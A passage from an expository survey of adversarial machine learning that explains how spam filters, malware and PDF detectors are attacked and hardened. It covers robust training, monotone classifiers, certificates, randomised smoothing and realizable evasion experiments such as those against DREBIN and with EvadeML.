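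Training on this loss looks difficult, because $s_i$ depends on which features the attacker deletes, and that depends on the weights. Writing a separate constraint for every possible set of deletions is hopeless. With 57 words and ten deletions there are about 43 billion sets. Globerson and Roweis avoid this with a cut-off $z_i$ for each example and a variable $v_{ij}$ for the amount by which contribution $j$ exceeds it:

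$$\min\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i\max\big(0,\ 1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+t_i\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge K z_i+\sum_j v_{ij},\quad v_{ij}\ge 0,\quad z_i+v_{ij}\ge y_iw_jx_{ij}$$

The constant $C$ sets the balance between fitting the examples and keeping the weights small. Suppose the contributions are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and $K = 2$. A cut-off of 1 leaves an excess of 2 on the largest contribution, so the total is $2\times1+2 = 4$, which is the sum of the two largest. A cut-off of 2 gives 5 and a cut-off of 0 gives 6. The lowest total over all cut-offs always equals the sum of the $K$ largest contributions, so the optimiser finds that sum while it adjusts the weights. Standard software can solve the resulting convex quadratic programme, but the programme has roughly one variable for every feature of every example. In 2006 this limited the method to a few thousand features and a few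 thousand examples.

Globerson and Roweis compared the robust classifier with an ordinary SVM on very small training sets. They chose 12 pairs of handwritten digits that an SVM found hard to tell apart, such as 4 and 9, and trained on 50 images of each digit. They then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images. The robust classifier's errors rose more slowly than the SVM's. They also trained on 50 emails at a time from two collections, one of 4,601 messages described by 57 terms and one of 5,000 messages described by 185. On the smaller collection, the robust classifier did better even with no terms deleted. On the larger one, it stayed ahead up to about 20 deletions, after which neither classifier did better than always guessing the more common class.

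These tests are limited evidence of how well the classifiers withstand an attacker, because the test deletions were random, while training assumed the worst possible ones. A setting of $K = 25$ worked best for telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, presumably because 50 random deletions do less harm than 50 chosen ones. The researchers also picked $K$ on held-out images with the same number of deletions as the test images, which a defender couldn't do before an attack.

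*Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* (2014) trained an SVM to minimise its average loss over random deletions. When more than 10% of the features were randomly deleted, this SVM made fewer errors on digits than Globerson and Roweis's method, which trains for the worst case. The comparison doesn't show which is better against someone who deliberately deletes the most useful features.

### How selecting fewer features can help the attacker

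A spammer who deletes "money" weakens his sales pitch, but he can write "cash" instead. Li and Vorobeychik named this kind of attack in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014). They showed that classifiers can become more vulnerable to it when engineers discard features that add little to accuracy, as they usually do to avoid overfitting. If most spam that mentions cash also mentions money, "cash" adds little, and the filter may end up with "money" alone. When the spammer then replaces "money" with "cash", the filter misses evidence of spam that it would have found if it had kept both words.

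Lowd and Meek's cost function adds up the cost of each changed feature separately, so it does not account for how similar a substituted word is to the original. Li and Vorobeychik group words that can replace one another, including misspellings, and assign a lower cost to swaps within a group. With this change, simulated spammers could disguise their messages at a much lower cost, and the reduction grew with the size of the groups.

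To measure the effect on feature selection, they trained four kinds of classifier on email from the Enron corporation, using between 5 and 1,000 words from a pool of 3,000. They ranked words by how much their frequency differed between spam and legitimate mail and kept the highest-ranked ones. Without an attacker, the error typically stopped falling at a moderate number of words. With an attacker, the best number of words was usually higher, and evasion could account for most of the remaining errors. Allowing the spammer to swap words for versions with up to two letters changed could raise the error further.

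The simplest remedy is to treat each group as one feature, so the filter records whether a message contains "money", "cash" or any other listed variant. On the Enron mail, this method often beat the Stackelberg filters of Brückner and Scheffer. It did relatively poorly on the Ling-Spam collection, where even an ordinary SVM made few errors. Somebody also has to list the substitutes in advance, and a spammer can look for one that isn't on the list.

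Their other remedy, an early version of the integer-programming method mentioned above, had lower error rates than the alternatives on all three collections they tried. When they allowed the simulated attacker more queries, the method gave weight to more features, which fits the finding that a defender should be slower to discard them. But it could handle only 10 to 30 features.

### Training, attacking and training again

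Another approach is to attack the classifier, add the successful attacks to the training data, and repeat. Practitioners had tried versions of this for years. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, wrote it down as a precise procedure that works with any learning algorithm and any simulated attacker:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
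2. For each malicious training example, compute the vector that the simulated attacker would use against this classifier.
3. Add every new vector to the training data, labelled as malicious, and keep all the earlier ones.
4. Train again on the enlarged data and return to step 2. Stop when the attacker produces nothing new.

In the four-word spam example, suppose training first produces the weights (5, 0.5, 0.5, 0). An attacker who can delete one word removes the first, and the score drops to −1.5. The loop adds the shortened message to the data as spam. If the next round of training produces (3, 1, 1, 1), the shortened message scores 0.5 and the filter blocks it. No single deletion now gets the original message past the filter, so the loop has nothing to add and stops.

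If the number of possible feature vectors is finite, the loop must stop eventually, and in the experiments that met the stopping condition it took between 5 and 20 rounds. The final classifier then comes with a guarantee. Let $\hat w$ be its weights, $L_N(\hat w)$ its loss on the enlarged data, and $L_A(\hat w)$ its loss when every malicious example is replaced by the attacker's response to $\hat w$. Then

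$$\min_w L_A(w)\ \le\ L_A(\hat w)\ \le\ L_N(\hat w)$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the loop stops only when the attacker's responses to the final classifier are already in the enlarged data. The data also contain the original malicious messages and the attacks from earlier rounds, but these cannot reduce the total, since no loss is negative. A low final training loss therefore means a low loss under attack.

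The bound covers only the training examples, and it doesn't measure how far the classifier is from the best possible one. It also depends on the simulated attacker finding the best evasion, which is NP-hard for many attack models. If real attackers find better evasions than the simulated one, the bound no longer applies to them. Li and colleagues simulate an attacker who improves one feature at a time from many random starting points, and they prove a weaker, probabilistic bound that allows for occasional failures. In their tests, the failure rate fell quickly as they added starting points. Some seemingly harmless changes also void the bound, such as removing old attacks to restore the original balance between spam and legitimate mail.

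On Enron mail with 30 features, the loop was nearly as accurate under attack as the integer-programming method and much faster, and it scaled to 2,000 features. Logistic regression, SVMs and a small neural network all became much harder to evade when trained with it, and their accuracy hardly depended on how reluctant the simulated spammer was to make changes. The loop still worked well when the defender assumed the wrong kind of cost function for the spammer.

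Li and colleagues also used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past an SVM filter. The people were significantly less successful than the optimised attacks. A filter retrained against a model of their behaviour caught more of their actual attempts. This is encouraging, but ten emails is a very small test.

### Adversarial training with gradients

Retraining from scratch after every attack would take far too long for a large neural network. The method of Mądry and colleagues, which researchers usually mean by adversarial training, follows the same scheme in much smaller steps. It takes a small batch of training examples and searches near each one for a point with a high loss. The search repeatedly moves every feature a little in the direction that increases the loss, and brings the point back if it leaves the perturbation set:

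$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_{\Delta(x)}\Big[x' + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is the step size, and $\Pi_{\Delta(x)}$ returns the nearest point inside Δ(x). The procedure then adjusts θ slightly to reduce the loss on the altered batch, discards the altered examples, and moves to the next batch. Under mild conditions, the gradient of the loss at the true worst point is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, so a small enough step reduces the robust risk if the search has found the worst point.

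Li and Vorobeychik warn that mixing attacks and training steps in this way loses their guarantee, particularly when the altered examples replace the originals. Balcan and colleagues show that the weights may never settle if the defender also trains to completion against each new attack. Consider a feature that averages +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, with ε = 0.02. Ordinary training gives it a positive weight. The attacker then shifts the averages to −0.01 and +0.01, and training on the shifted examples makes the weight negative. The attacker's best shift from the original averages is now in the opposite direction, to +0.03 and −0.03, and training makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that this cycle never ends when there are enough features of this kind and regularisation is strong enough. Dalvi and colleagues had seen a similar cycle in their simulated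 spam contest.

Balcan's group built a test with 2,000 weak features of this sort and one strong feature, which matches the right label 70% of the time and can't be reversed by the attacker. Repeated full retraining produced a linear classifier that was right on 100% of unaltered examples and on none under attack. Training with the exact ε formula from the start of this section produced one that was right on 70% of examples, both unaltered and under attack.

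In a further test, on handwritten zeros and ones, Balcan and colleagues varied the number of training steps after each attack. With one step, the loop produced a classifier about as robust as the one trained with the exact formula. Two steps lowered accuracy under attack by about 10 percentage points, and three lowered it by almost 20. Balcan and colleagues call the one-step result surprising, but for a linear classifier it follows from the formula, because the two procedures use the same gradient as long as the defender recomputes the attack after every step. Robustness falls when training continues against an outdated attack. Neural networks have no exact formula, so frequent attacks and small steps matter even more for them, and so does the strength of the search for the worst change.

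### The cost in ordinary accuracy

In the test with 2,000 weak features, robust training reduced accuracy on unaltered examples from 100% to 70%. The weak features add up to about +20 in one class and −20 in the other, with a standard deviation of only 0.45, so together they identify the class almost perfectly. But an attacker who moves each of them by 0.02 shifts the sum by 40, which turns +20 into −20. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore them and rely on the one remaining feature, which is right 70% of the time.

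The problem comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), which contains a proof for a similar constructed case. In that case, an ordinary SVM correctly classifies at least 99% of unaltered examples but at most 1% under attack, and robust training gives every weak feature zero weight.

This loss of accuracy depends heavily on the attack model. The ε box lets the attacker move all 2,000 features at once. If he could move only ten of them by the same 0.02, the sum would fall from 20 to 19.8, and a classifier that used every weak feature would be both accurate and robust. Robust training discards weak features in this case because the attacker can change them all without penalty, while Li and Vorobeychik's spam filters needed more features because their attacker was penalized for each change.

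The losses on real data are smaller. Brückner's Nash filter did only slightly worse than an ordinary one when the sender changed nothing. Li and colleagues found that their retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than ordinary ones on unaltered digits, and were sometimes better. They had some reason to expect a loss, because the loop adds only malicious examples, which gives that class more influence. But digits are easy to classify, and the simulation penalized the attacker for making changes, so the result doesn't show that classifiers can in general be made robust without doing worse on unaltered data.

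Most of the special-purpose methods described here are now mainly of historical interest. Globerson and Roweis's programme and the integer-programming method were too slow for large models. Penalties on the weights are still routinely used in 2026, mostly to avoid overfitting, and the gradient version of adversarial training remains the standard way to train a neural network against evasion. NIST's 2025 guidance lists adversarial training among three classes of defence that have held up against evasion attacks, but warns that it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data and makes training require much more computation.

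## When can robustness be proved, and what does the proof assume?

Most of the results so far come from tests against particular simulated attackers. A proof can also cover attacks that nobody has tried, but only those in a specified set. There are three common ways to define this set.

A certificate proves that no vector in Δ(x) changes the verdict on a single input $x$. The formula for a linear classifier in the ε box provides one. In the earlier example, no attack could remove more than 0.45 from the margin, so the spam message with a margin of 0.5 has a certificate. The proof uses only the perturbation set around that message, not the attacker's costs, knowledge or search method. The certificate does not cover other messages, which may have smaller margins, such as 0.4.

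*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) calls this local robustness and contrasts it with global properties, which hold for every possible input. One such property is that raising a certain feature never lowers the score. The theorem then relies on the attack model for a list of the changes an attacker can make and the direction of each. A global property still holds when malware changes after training or when an attacker deliberately starts from an unusual file.

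A statistical guarantee bounds the robust risk on new cases. It requires Δ(x) to be defined for every $x$, and it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution $D$ as the old ones. The simplest version combines certificates with a test set. Suppose a filter gives the right verdict, with a certificate, on 900 of 1,000 fresh messages. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 95% confidence that the filter will be right on at least 86% of messages from the same source, whatever an attacker does inside Δ(x). If spammers start writing different messages, the 86% no longer applies, although each of the 900 certificates is still valid.

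### Monotone classifiers

A monotone classifier's score never falls when a feature rises. For a linear classifier, this means no weight is negative. Graham's filter isn't monotone, since adding the word "describe" lowers a message's score. Adding innocent words to a message couldn't lower its score under a monotone filter, but the filter also couldn't use those words as evidence of legitimate mail.

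In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) built a monotone detector for Windows programs. They started with about 200,000 features that earlier researchers had extracted from reports by VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. For each type of feature, they asked whether an attacker could easily switch it on or off without breaking the malware. They dropped features that were easy to change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They kept imports because a program can easily import a library function it never uses, but removing an import means finding another way to do the same job. They set the signature feature to 1 when a trusted company's digital signature is missing, because such a signature is easy to strip and hard to obtain.

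Malware authors often hide a program's contents with a tool called a packer. Switching packers lowers one feature and raises another, so Incer and colleagues had to replace all the packer features with a single one that records whether the program uses any packer. About 100,000 features remained.

Incer and colleagues trained the detector on 500,000 scans from before a chosen date, tested it on the next 40,000, and repeated this for five dates. With about 1% of harmless files wrongly flagged, it caught 61.9% of the malware on average. An ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6%. They call the difference the "cost of security", but it reflects both the monotonicity constraint and the loss of half the features. When they flagged a file if either classifier did, they caught 73% of the malware, again with about 1% of harmless files flagged. An attacker limited to the edits in their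 attack model couldn't disguise the 56% that the monotone classifier caught, but could disguise the other 17%.

The guarantee applies only to malware that the detector catches in its original form. The version trained on data up to March 2013 remained monotone, but its detection rate fell from 57% on malware that appeared immediately afterwards to 44% on malware from June 2014, while its false alarm rate rose from 1% to 4.6%.

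Microsoft added monotone models to its Defender antivirus in late 2018, citing this work. They detect less malware overall than ordinary classifiers but catch some files the others miss, so Microsoft runs both. According to Microsoft, one of the monotone models blocked malware on about 200,000 devices a month.

### The proof and its converse

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the general theorem behind such detectors. Let $M$ be the attacker's capability set, and write $P \preceq_M P'$ if he can turn program $P$ into $P'$ with edits from $M$. Suppose every such edit leaves each feature the same or raises it, and the classifier $f$ is monotone. Then

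$$P \preceq_M P' \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(P) \le \varphi(P') \;\Rightarrow\; f(\varphi(P)) \le f(\varphi(P'))$$

If $P$ scores at or above the malware threshold, so does $P'$, and therefore no sequence of edits can change a malicious verdict to benign. This holds for any number or size of edits, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. The guarantee covers only malicious verdicts, which is enough because malware authors don't want harmless files flagged.

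Engineers can enforce the second arrow during training because it is a property of the classifier. The first arrow is a claim about software, and it can fail even when the attacker only adds things. For example, some detectors record each character's share of a file's readable text, and adding other characters lowers that share.

Gimenez and colleagues also argue for the converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a step $g$ that processes the features, followed by a monotone classifier. Their proof ranks feature vectors by the detector's score and assumes that edits never lower the rank. However, their definition of robustness applies only to the verdict, not the score. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector can be robust even if an edit lowers a file's score from 0.9 to 0.7, and the ranking argument then fails.

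The argument works if the verdict replaces the score. Let $g$ be 1 when the detector calls a file malicious and 0 otherwise. If the detector is robust, no edit can lower $g$ from 1 to 0, so a classifier that takes $g$ as its feature and outputs it is monotone. The converse is therefore true but almost trivial, because the processed feature is the verdict of an existing robust detector. Still, an engineer who considers only monotone classifiers on processed features doesn't exclude any robust verdicts.

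### Learning which features to combine

Suppose a Windows program can open files with either of two equivalent system calls, A and B. A malicious program that uses A three times and B once has counts of (3, 1). If the attacker replaces one A with B, the counts become (2, 2). A monotone classifier that uses the counts separately may now give the program a lower score, because the count of A has fallen. A monotone classifier that uses only the sum gives the same score as before, because the sum is still 4. Incer solved a similar problem by hand with a single packer feature.

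Gimenez and colleagues designed a neural network, ERDALT, to learn such combinations from examples of attacks. Its first layer, $L$, computes weighted sums of the features, and the remaining layers are monotone. Let δ be the change that one edit makes to the feature vector, which is (−1, +1) for the swap. Training penalises the network whenever $L(\delta)$ has a negative entry. If $L(\delta) \ge 0$ for every edit the attacker can make, then after $n$ edits

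$$L(\varphi(P')) - L(\varphi(P)) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} L(\delta_j) \ge 0$$

because $L$ is linear. The inputs to the monotone layers cannot fall, so neither can the score. The theorem requires a finite number of possible changes δ, all of them known during training. In practice, the network learns from a sample of attacks, so Gimenez and colleagues describe ERDALT as empirically robust and don't claim a certificate for it.

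They tested several detectors with eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught. In the table, accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. Robustness is the share of the 200 files that none of the attacks disguised. EMBER is a widely used set of several thousand features, and the hand-picked set has 40 features that are hard for an attacker to lower.

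| Detector | Features | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | EMBER, minus features that known attacks lower | 95.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary neural network | Hand-picked | 89.9% | 100% |
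| Monotone neural network | Hand-picked | 69.0% | 100% |

On the EMBER features, the monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one. Attacks can lower many of those features, so a monotone classifier alone provides no robustness guarantee. ERDALT's first layer reached 91% robustness without the monotone constraint and 96% with it.

A simpler method did better than ERDALT on both measures. It discards every feature that any of the example attacks lowered and trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the rest. This forest isn't monotone, so its 100% is a test result that the theorem doesn't guarantee. If attacks could disguise 1.5% of all malware, a sample of 200 files would still contain no successful attacks about one time in twenty. The training examples and the test attacks also appear to come from the same software package, which favours every method that learned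 from the examples.

### One new edit

In the example with two system calls, suppose the detector flags any program with a combined count of 3 or more, and the malicious program has a count of 4. The attacker then discovers a third call, C, that does the same job but isn't part of the sum. Each replacement of A with C lowers the sum by 1, so after two replacements the program passes as harmless. The theorem gives no partial protection here. Its guarantee covered any number of edits only because none of them could lower the sum, and the attacker can now repeat one that does.

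Including C in the sum restores the guarantee, but this doesn't work for edits that change no other feature. Suppose the attacker can insert a useless call to A and can also remove a real one without changing any other feature. The first edit requires $L$ to give A a weight of at least zero, and the second requires a weight of at most zero. The weight must therefore be exactly zero, so the detector can't use A. As the list of edits grows, fewer combinations of features satisfy the theorem.

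An attacker might gain such an edit through Incer's signature feature. Microsoft describes criminals who impersonated legitimate companies to obtain trusted signing certificates for their malware. Incer and colleagues trusted only signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their data, and checked the list by hand, so a certificate for an unknown firm wouldn't help. But a criminal who obtained one in the name of a listed company could lower the feature from 1 to 0. Microsoft's monotone models don't use certificates.

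### The price of monotonicity

If a harmless app has every feature that a malicious app has, a monotone detector can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, found this problem for 32% of the Android malware they studied when the detector read 10,000 selected features. When it read every text string that the feature extractor produced, the share fell to 3%.

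Herzog and colleagues' detector, MalSets, converts each of an app's strings into a row of numbers, keeps the largest value in each column, and adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. An extra string can raise a maximum but never lower it, so adding strings cannot lower the app's score. Herzog and colleagues ran five attacks that inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps, and none of them got a detected malicious app past MalSets. The proof already implied this result, so the experiment is more useful for measuring accuracy. MalSets had an F-measure of .384, compared with .481 for the same design without the monotone final step and .239 for an older monotone detector. The strongest attack evaded the more accurate, non-monotone version about 96% of the time. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also remove or obfuscate features, but leave such edits out of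 their attack model.

Monotonicity does not help with a feature that an attacker can set to any value, and discarding all such features wastes information. Chen and colleagues therefore train classifiers to satisfy other global properties. One, which they call stability, limits how much altering any one of these features can change the score. If the limit is 1 and a malicious account scores 3.5 points above the threshold, the attacker has to alter at least four of them. Another requires that if the classifier is, for example, 98% confident that an account is malicious, no change to these features can make it classify the account as benign.

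To enforce a property, a verification program searches for a pair of inputs that violates it. Training then adjusts the classifier to remove that violation, and the process repeats until the verifier proves that none remain. A Twitter spam account detector trained to satisfy five properties at once had a 5.4% lower detection rate and a 0.1% higher false positive rate than an unconstrained classifier.

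### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces certificates for individual inputs and covers changes in any direction, as long as they are small. It runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common verdict. If the features record presence or absence, the random step can hide each one independently with probability $q$. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier calls such a copy malicious. An attacker who alters $k$ features has no effect on a copy in which all $k$ are hidden, and this happens with probability $q^k$. His changes can therefore lower $p$ by at most $1 - q^k$, and the verdict remains malicious if

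$$p - (1 - q^k) > \tfrac12$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.95$, this certifies the prediction against any five changes, since $0.95 - 0.41 = 0.54$, but not against six. Even if $p$ were 1, the limit would be six. Hiding 99% of the features raises that limit to 68, but the classifier then has to classify each copy from only 1% of the features. The defender estimates $p$ from many copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

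If the features are continuous, the usual choice is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each one. A 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certifies every change whose Euclidean length is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and $p = 0.99$, the limit is about 1.16, which covers a change of 1.16 to one feature or of 0.116 to each of 100 features.

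Other versions of smoothing measure the size of a change in units that suit the input. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) randomly deletes elements of a sequence, such as the bytes of a program, and certifies robustness to a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to the discrete features of Windows programs by hiding related features in groups and adding noise. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) doesn't use smoothing, but it also uses a measure suited to its input, which is distance on the tree of objects that makes up a PDF file. Herzog and colleagues note that its verified properties can cover the insertion of whole pages from harmless documents.

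Gimenez and colleagues object that a limit on the size of the changes is unrealistic for malware, because nobody looks at the file and its author can add as much as he likes. This is a strong objection to relying on smoothing to defend against padding. A monotone detector withstands unlimited additions, but its guarantee fails if the attacker removes a few features, which a smoothed detector can withstand.

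### What can be learned when the perturbation set is known?

A certificate or a monotonicity proof applies to a classifier that has already been trained. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) ask when a training procedure is guaranteed to produce a classifier with low robust risk on new cases. They assume that Δ(x) is known during training and that training examples and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution.

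Their answer depends on the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. Linear classifiers with $n$ features and an offset have a VC dimension of $n + 1$. In ordinary learning, any class with a finite VC dimension can be learned, given enough examples, by picking the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

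Montasser and colleagues prove that picking a classifier from a given class can fail against an attacker, even if the class has a VC dimension of 1 and contains a classifier with zero robust risk. For a procedure that sees $m$ training examples, they take $3m$ inputs whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Every classifier in the class is right on the unaltered inputs but has a weak point in exactly $m$ of the perturbation sets, and the class contains one classifier for each possible choice of those $m$. No two classifiers share a weak point, which keeps the VC dimension low. Examples are drawn only from the $2m$ inputs around which one particular classifier has no weak point. The training examples reveal at most half of these inputs, so the procedure has to guess which other inputs its classifier can safely be weak around. For any procedure that picks a member of the class, some distribution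 of this kind gives at least a 1 in 7 chance that the chosen classifier's robust risk exceeds 1/8. Montasser and colleagues then combine such classes for every $m$ into a single class for which no number of examples is enough.

The problem disappears if the procedure may return something outside the class. Montasser and colleagues train many classifiers, each on a small part of the data and each with no robust errors on its part. They then combine them so that, at every point an attacker could reach from any training example, most of them give the right answer. The final verdict is a majority vote, which need not behave like any single member of the class. Let $d$ be the VC dimension, α the robust risk one is willing to accept and β the permitted probability of failure. If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, the number of examples needed is at most of the order

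$$\frac{d\,d^*}{\alpha}\log\frac{d\,d^*}{\alpha} + \frac1\alpha\log\frac1\beta$$

The dual VC dimension $d^*$ is always less than $2^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. For linear classifiers it grows only in proportion to $d$, but in the worst case the number of examples is exponential in $d$. A similar bound, with α² in place of α, covers classes that contain no perfectly robust classifier.

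Every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable for any known perturbation set Δ(x), however large. The guarantee is relative to the best classifier in the class, so if Δ(x) is so large that every member does badly, the learned classifier may do badly too. The theorem bounds the number of examples needed but not the computing time. Its learning procedure repeatedly needs a classifier with no robust errors on part of the data, and finding such a neural network can be very hard. Δ(x) must also be specified before learning starts, since learning with an unknown perturbation set is a different problem.

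## Does protection against altered feature vectors protect against altered files?

The guarantees and training methods described so far mostly concern altered feature vectors, but a malware author alters a file. Whether they protect a detector against those edits depends on which feature vectors the edits can produce.

In one simple case, the protection carries over completely. Let $R(z)$ be the set of feature vectors of all the working files that an attacker can make from a file $z$, whose own vector is $x = \varphi(z)$. If Δ(x) contains all of $R(z)$, then

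$$\max_{x'\in R(z)} L(\theta,x',y)\ \le\ \max_{x'\in\Delta(x)} L(\theta,x',y)$$

since enlarging the set can't lower the highest loss. Pierazzi and colleagues prove a version of this. An edited file can evade a detector only if the detector also has a weak point among the vectors that satisfy the constraints on real edits.

Nobody can list $R(z)$ for a PDF or a phone app, so engineers use a simpler set, usually all the vectors within some distance of $x$. This set can omit vectors that the attacker can reach and include vectors that no working file has. Experiments on real files show that both errors matter.

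### How real edits move features

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from detecting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The features include the number of bytes sent, the number of connections and the number of bytes per connection. Ten connections of 200 bytes each give the vector (2,000, 10, 200). If an attack lowers only the first number to 1,500, no network traffic can match the result, because the first number must equal the product of the other two. In the paper's experiments, a standard gradient attack on a botnet detector produced no vectors that satisfied the known constraints of this kind.

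Images have almost no such constraints. An attacker can set each pixel separately, so nearly every small change to the feature vector corresponds to a possible image. He can also use the gradient of the classifier's score to find which pixels to alter. He can't use it the same way for software, because a program's features are typically present or absent and the gradient doesn't identify which code edit would produce the change he wants.

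One edit to a program usually moves several features. Suppose the attacker wants his program to contain a call to a harmless system function. The call needs valid parameters and may need an extra library, and both can show up as further features. If δ is the change he wanted and η collects the side-effect features, the edited file $z'$ has the vector

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta$$

In a linear detector, the harmless call might lower the malware score by 1.0 while the code that comes with it raises the score by 1.2, so the edit would make the program look more suspicious. Side-effect features can also help the attacker, and the same code can have different side effects in different programs. The attacker generally can't calculate these side effects, η, in advance, so he has to make the edit and check the result.

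### What counts as a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that an edited object has to meet. The attacker must be able to make the necessary edits, and in software he can often add code but not remove it. The object must also keep the behaviour he cares about. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run tests, for example by opening a malicious file on an isolated machine and checking that it still does its damage. This condition is easy to fail, and an earlier attack on Android malware detectors broke most of the apps it changed.

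The altered object must look plausible to anyone who inspects it and survive preprocessing, meaning any automatic cleaning before feature extraction. For example, an attack that only adds unused permissions to an app fails if the defender deletes unused permissions first. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a proofreading program on sentences that two attacks had altered to fool a text classifier. The program filtered out 87.4% of the successful examples from an attack that misspells words, but only 7.3% of those from an attack that substitutes synonyms.

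These conditions are stricter in some settings than in others. Every malware author needs working malware, but plausibility matters little if no person examines the file. A study may overestimate an attack's strength if it leaves out preprocessing, or underestimate it if it requires too much plausibility.

### A hardened Android detector

Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that meets all four conditions and tried it on DREBIN, a linear SVM that classifies Android apps by the permissions, web addresses and other components they contain. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that limits the size of every weight. As explained earlier, small, even weights are the right defence against an attacker who can make only limited changes to the features.

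Pierazzi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector. The attacker copies code from harmless apps into a malicious one, and the copied code never runs, so it can't interfere with the malware. The researchers collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, about 17,600 of them malicious, and trained the detectors on two thirds of the apps. The remaining third contained 5,952 malicious apps, of which the standard detector caught 5,330 and the hardened one 4,108. The attack on each detector started from the malicious apps it had caught.

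Every app that the attack managed to rebuild got past the detector, whether standard or hardened. Bugs in a program the attack relied on kept it from rebuilding the rest. Counting those cases as failures, the attack succeeded 89.5% of the time against the standard detector and 80.4% against the hardened one. When the attacker required a score well inside the harmless range, the rates were 85.0% and 73.3%. The attack took less than 100 seconds for most apps. The researchers checked that the altered apps would install and start, but relied on the design of the attack to preserve the rest of their behaviour.

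The hardened detector did force the attacker to change more features. This was less of an obstacle than it would be if each feature had to be changed separately, because one piece of copied code can bring in several features, and adding another piece takes very little effort. Pierazzi and colleagues found that the apps that evaded the hardened detector differed little in size and other statistics from those that evaded the standard one, so counting altered features had exaggerated the protection.

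Because this attack only adds code, a monotone detector with suitable features would resist it. Pierazzi and colleagues raise the possibility of doing the reverse, inserting a small amount of malicious code into a harmless app. The monotonicity theorem wouldn't prevent this, since the attacker would start from a file that the detector correctly classifies as harmless.

### Four PDF detectors

The Android study attacked a detector that had been hardened in feature space, but didn't compare it with one trained on real attacks. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) made that comparison for malicious PDFs. A PDF is a collection of linked objects, such as pages, images and scripts. Two of the detectors it tested, SL2013 and Hidost, record which positions in this structure are occupied. SL2013 has 6,087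 such features, and Hidost, which merges those with equivalent meanings, has 961. Another, PDFRate, has 135 features that describe the file's contents and metadata, such as the author's name. Tong and colleagues tested PDFRate both with numerical features and with a binary version that records only whether each feature is zero.

The real attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in actual PDFs. It reads the detector's score for each variant and produces the next generation from the most promising ones. An isolated test machine checks whether each variant is still malicious.

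Their feature-space attacker changes the vector directly. He looks for a vector $x'$ that minimises

$$f(x') + \lambda \sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2$$

where $f$ is the detector's malware score and λ is the price of a change. Tong and colleagues put each attack into the retraining loop described earlier and then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files that they had kept out of training. The table shows how many of the 100 files the attack failed to disguise.

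| Detector | Untreated | Feature-space retraining | Retraining on EvadeML | Feature-space retraining with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | 96% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, binary | 100% | 100% | not needed | 100% |

With only 100 files, the difference between 96% and 98% means little. The gap between 62% and 96% on SL2013 and the gap on Hidost are both much too large to be due to chance. On both structural detectors, feature-space retraining helped a great deal but left about a third of the files open to attack. After retraining on EvadeML, the same features and the same kind of SVM could resist almost every attempt, so this weakness was avoidable.

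Feature-space retraining was fully sufficient for PDFRate. The binary version didn't need it, which suggests that EvadeML had succeeded against the numerical version by changing the sizes of features rather than by switching them on or off. The choice of features can therefore matter as much as the training method. However, retraining made the numerical version noticeably worse at catching unaltered malware when the permitted false alarm rate was very low.

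### Features that the attacker has to keep

The last column of the table comes from a small change to the simulated attack. Tong and colleagues identified conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without disabling the malware, and kept the simulated attack from altering them. They found eight in SL2013, seven in Hidost and four in the binary PDFRate. One of these features indicates a script that runs when someone opens the file.

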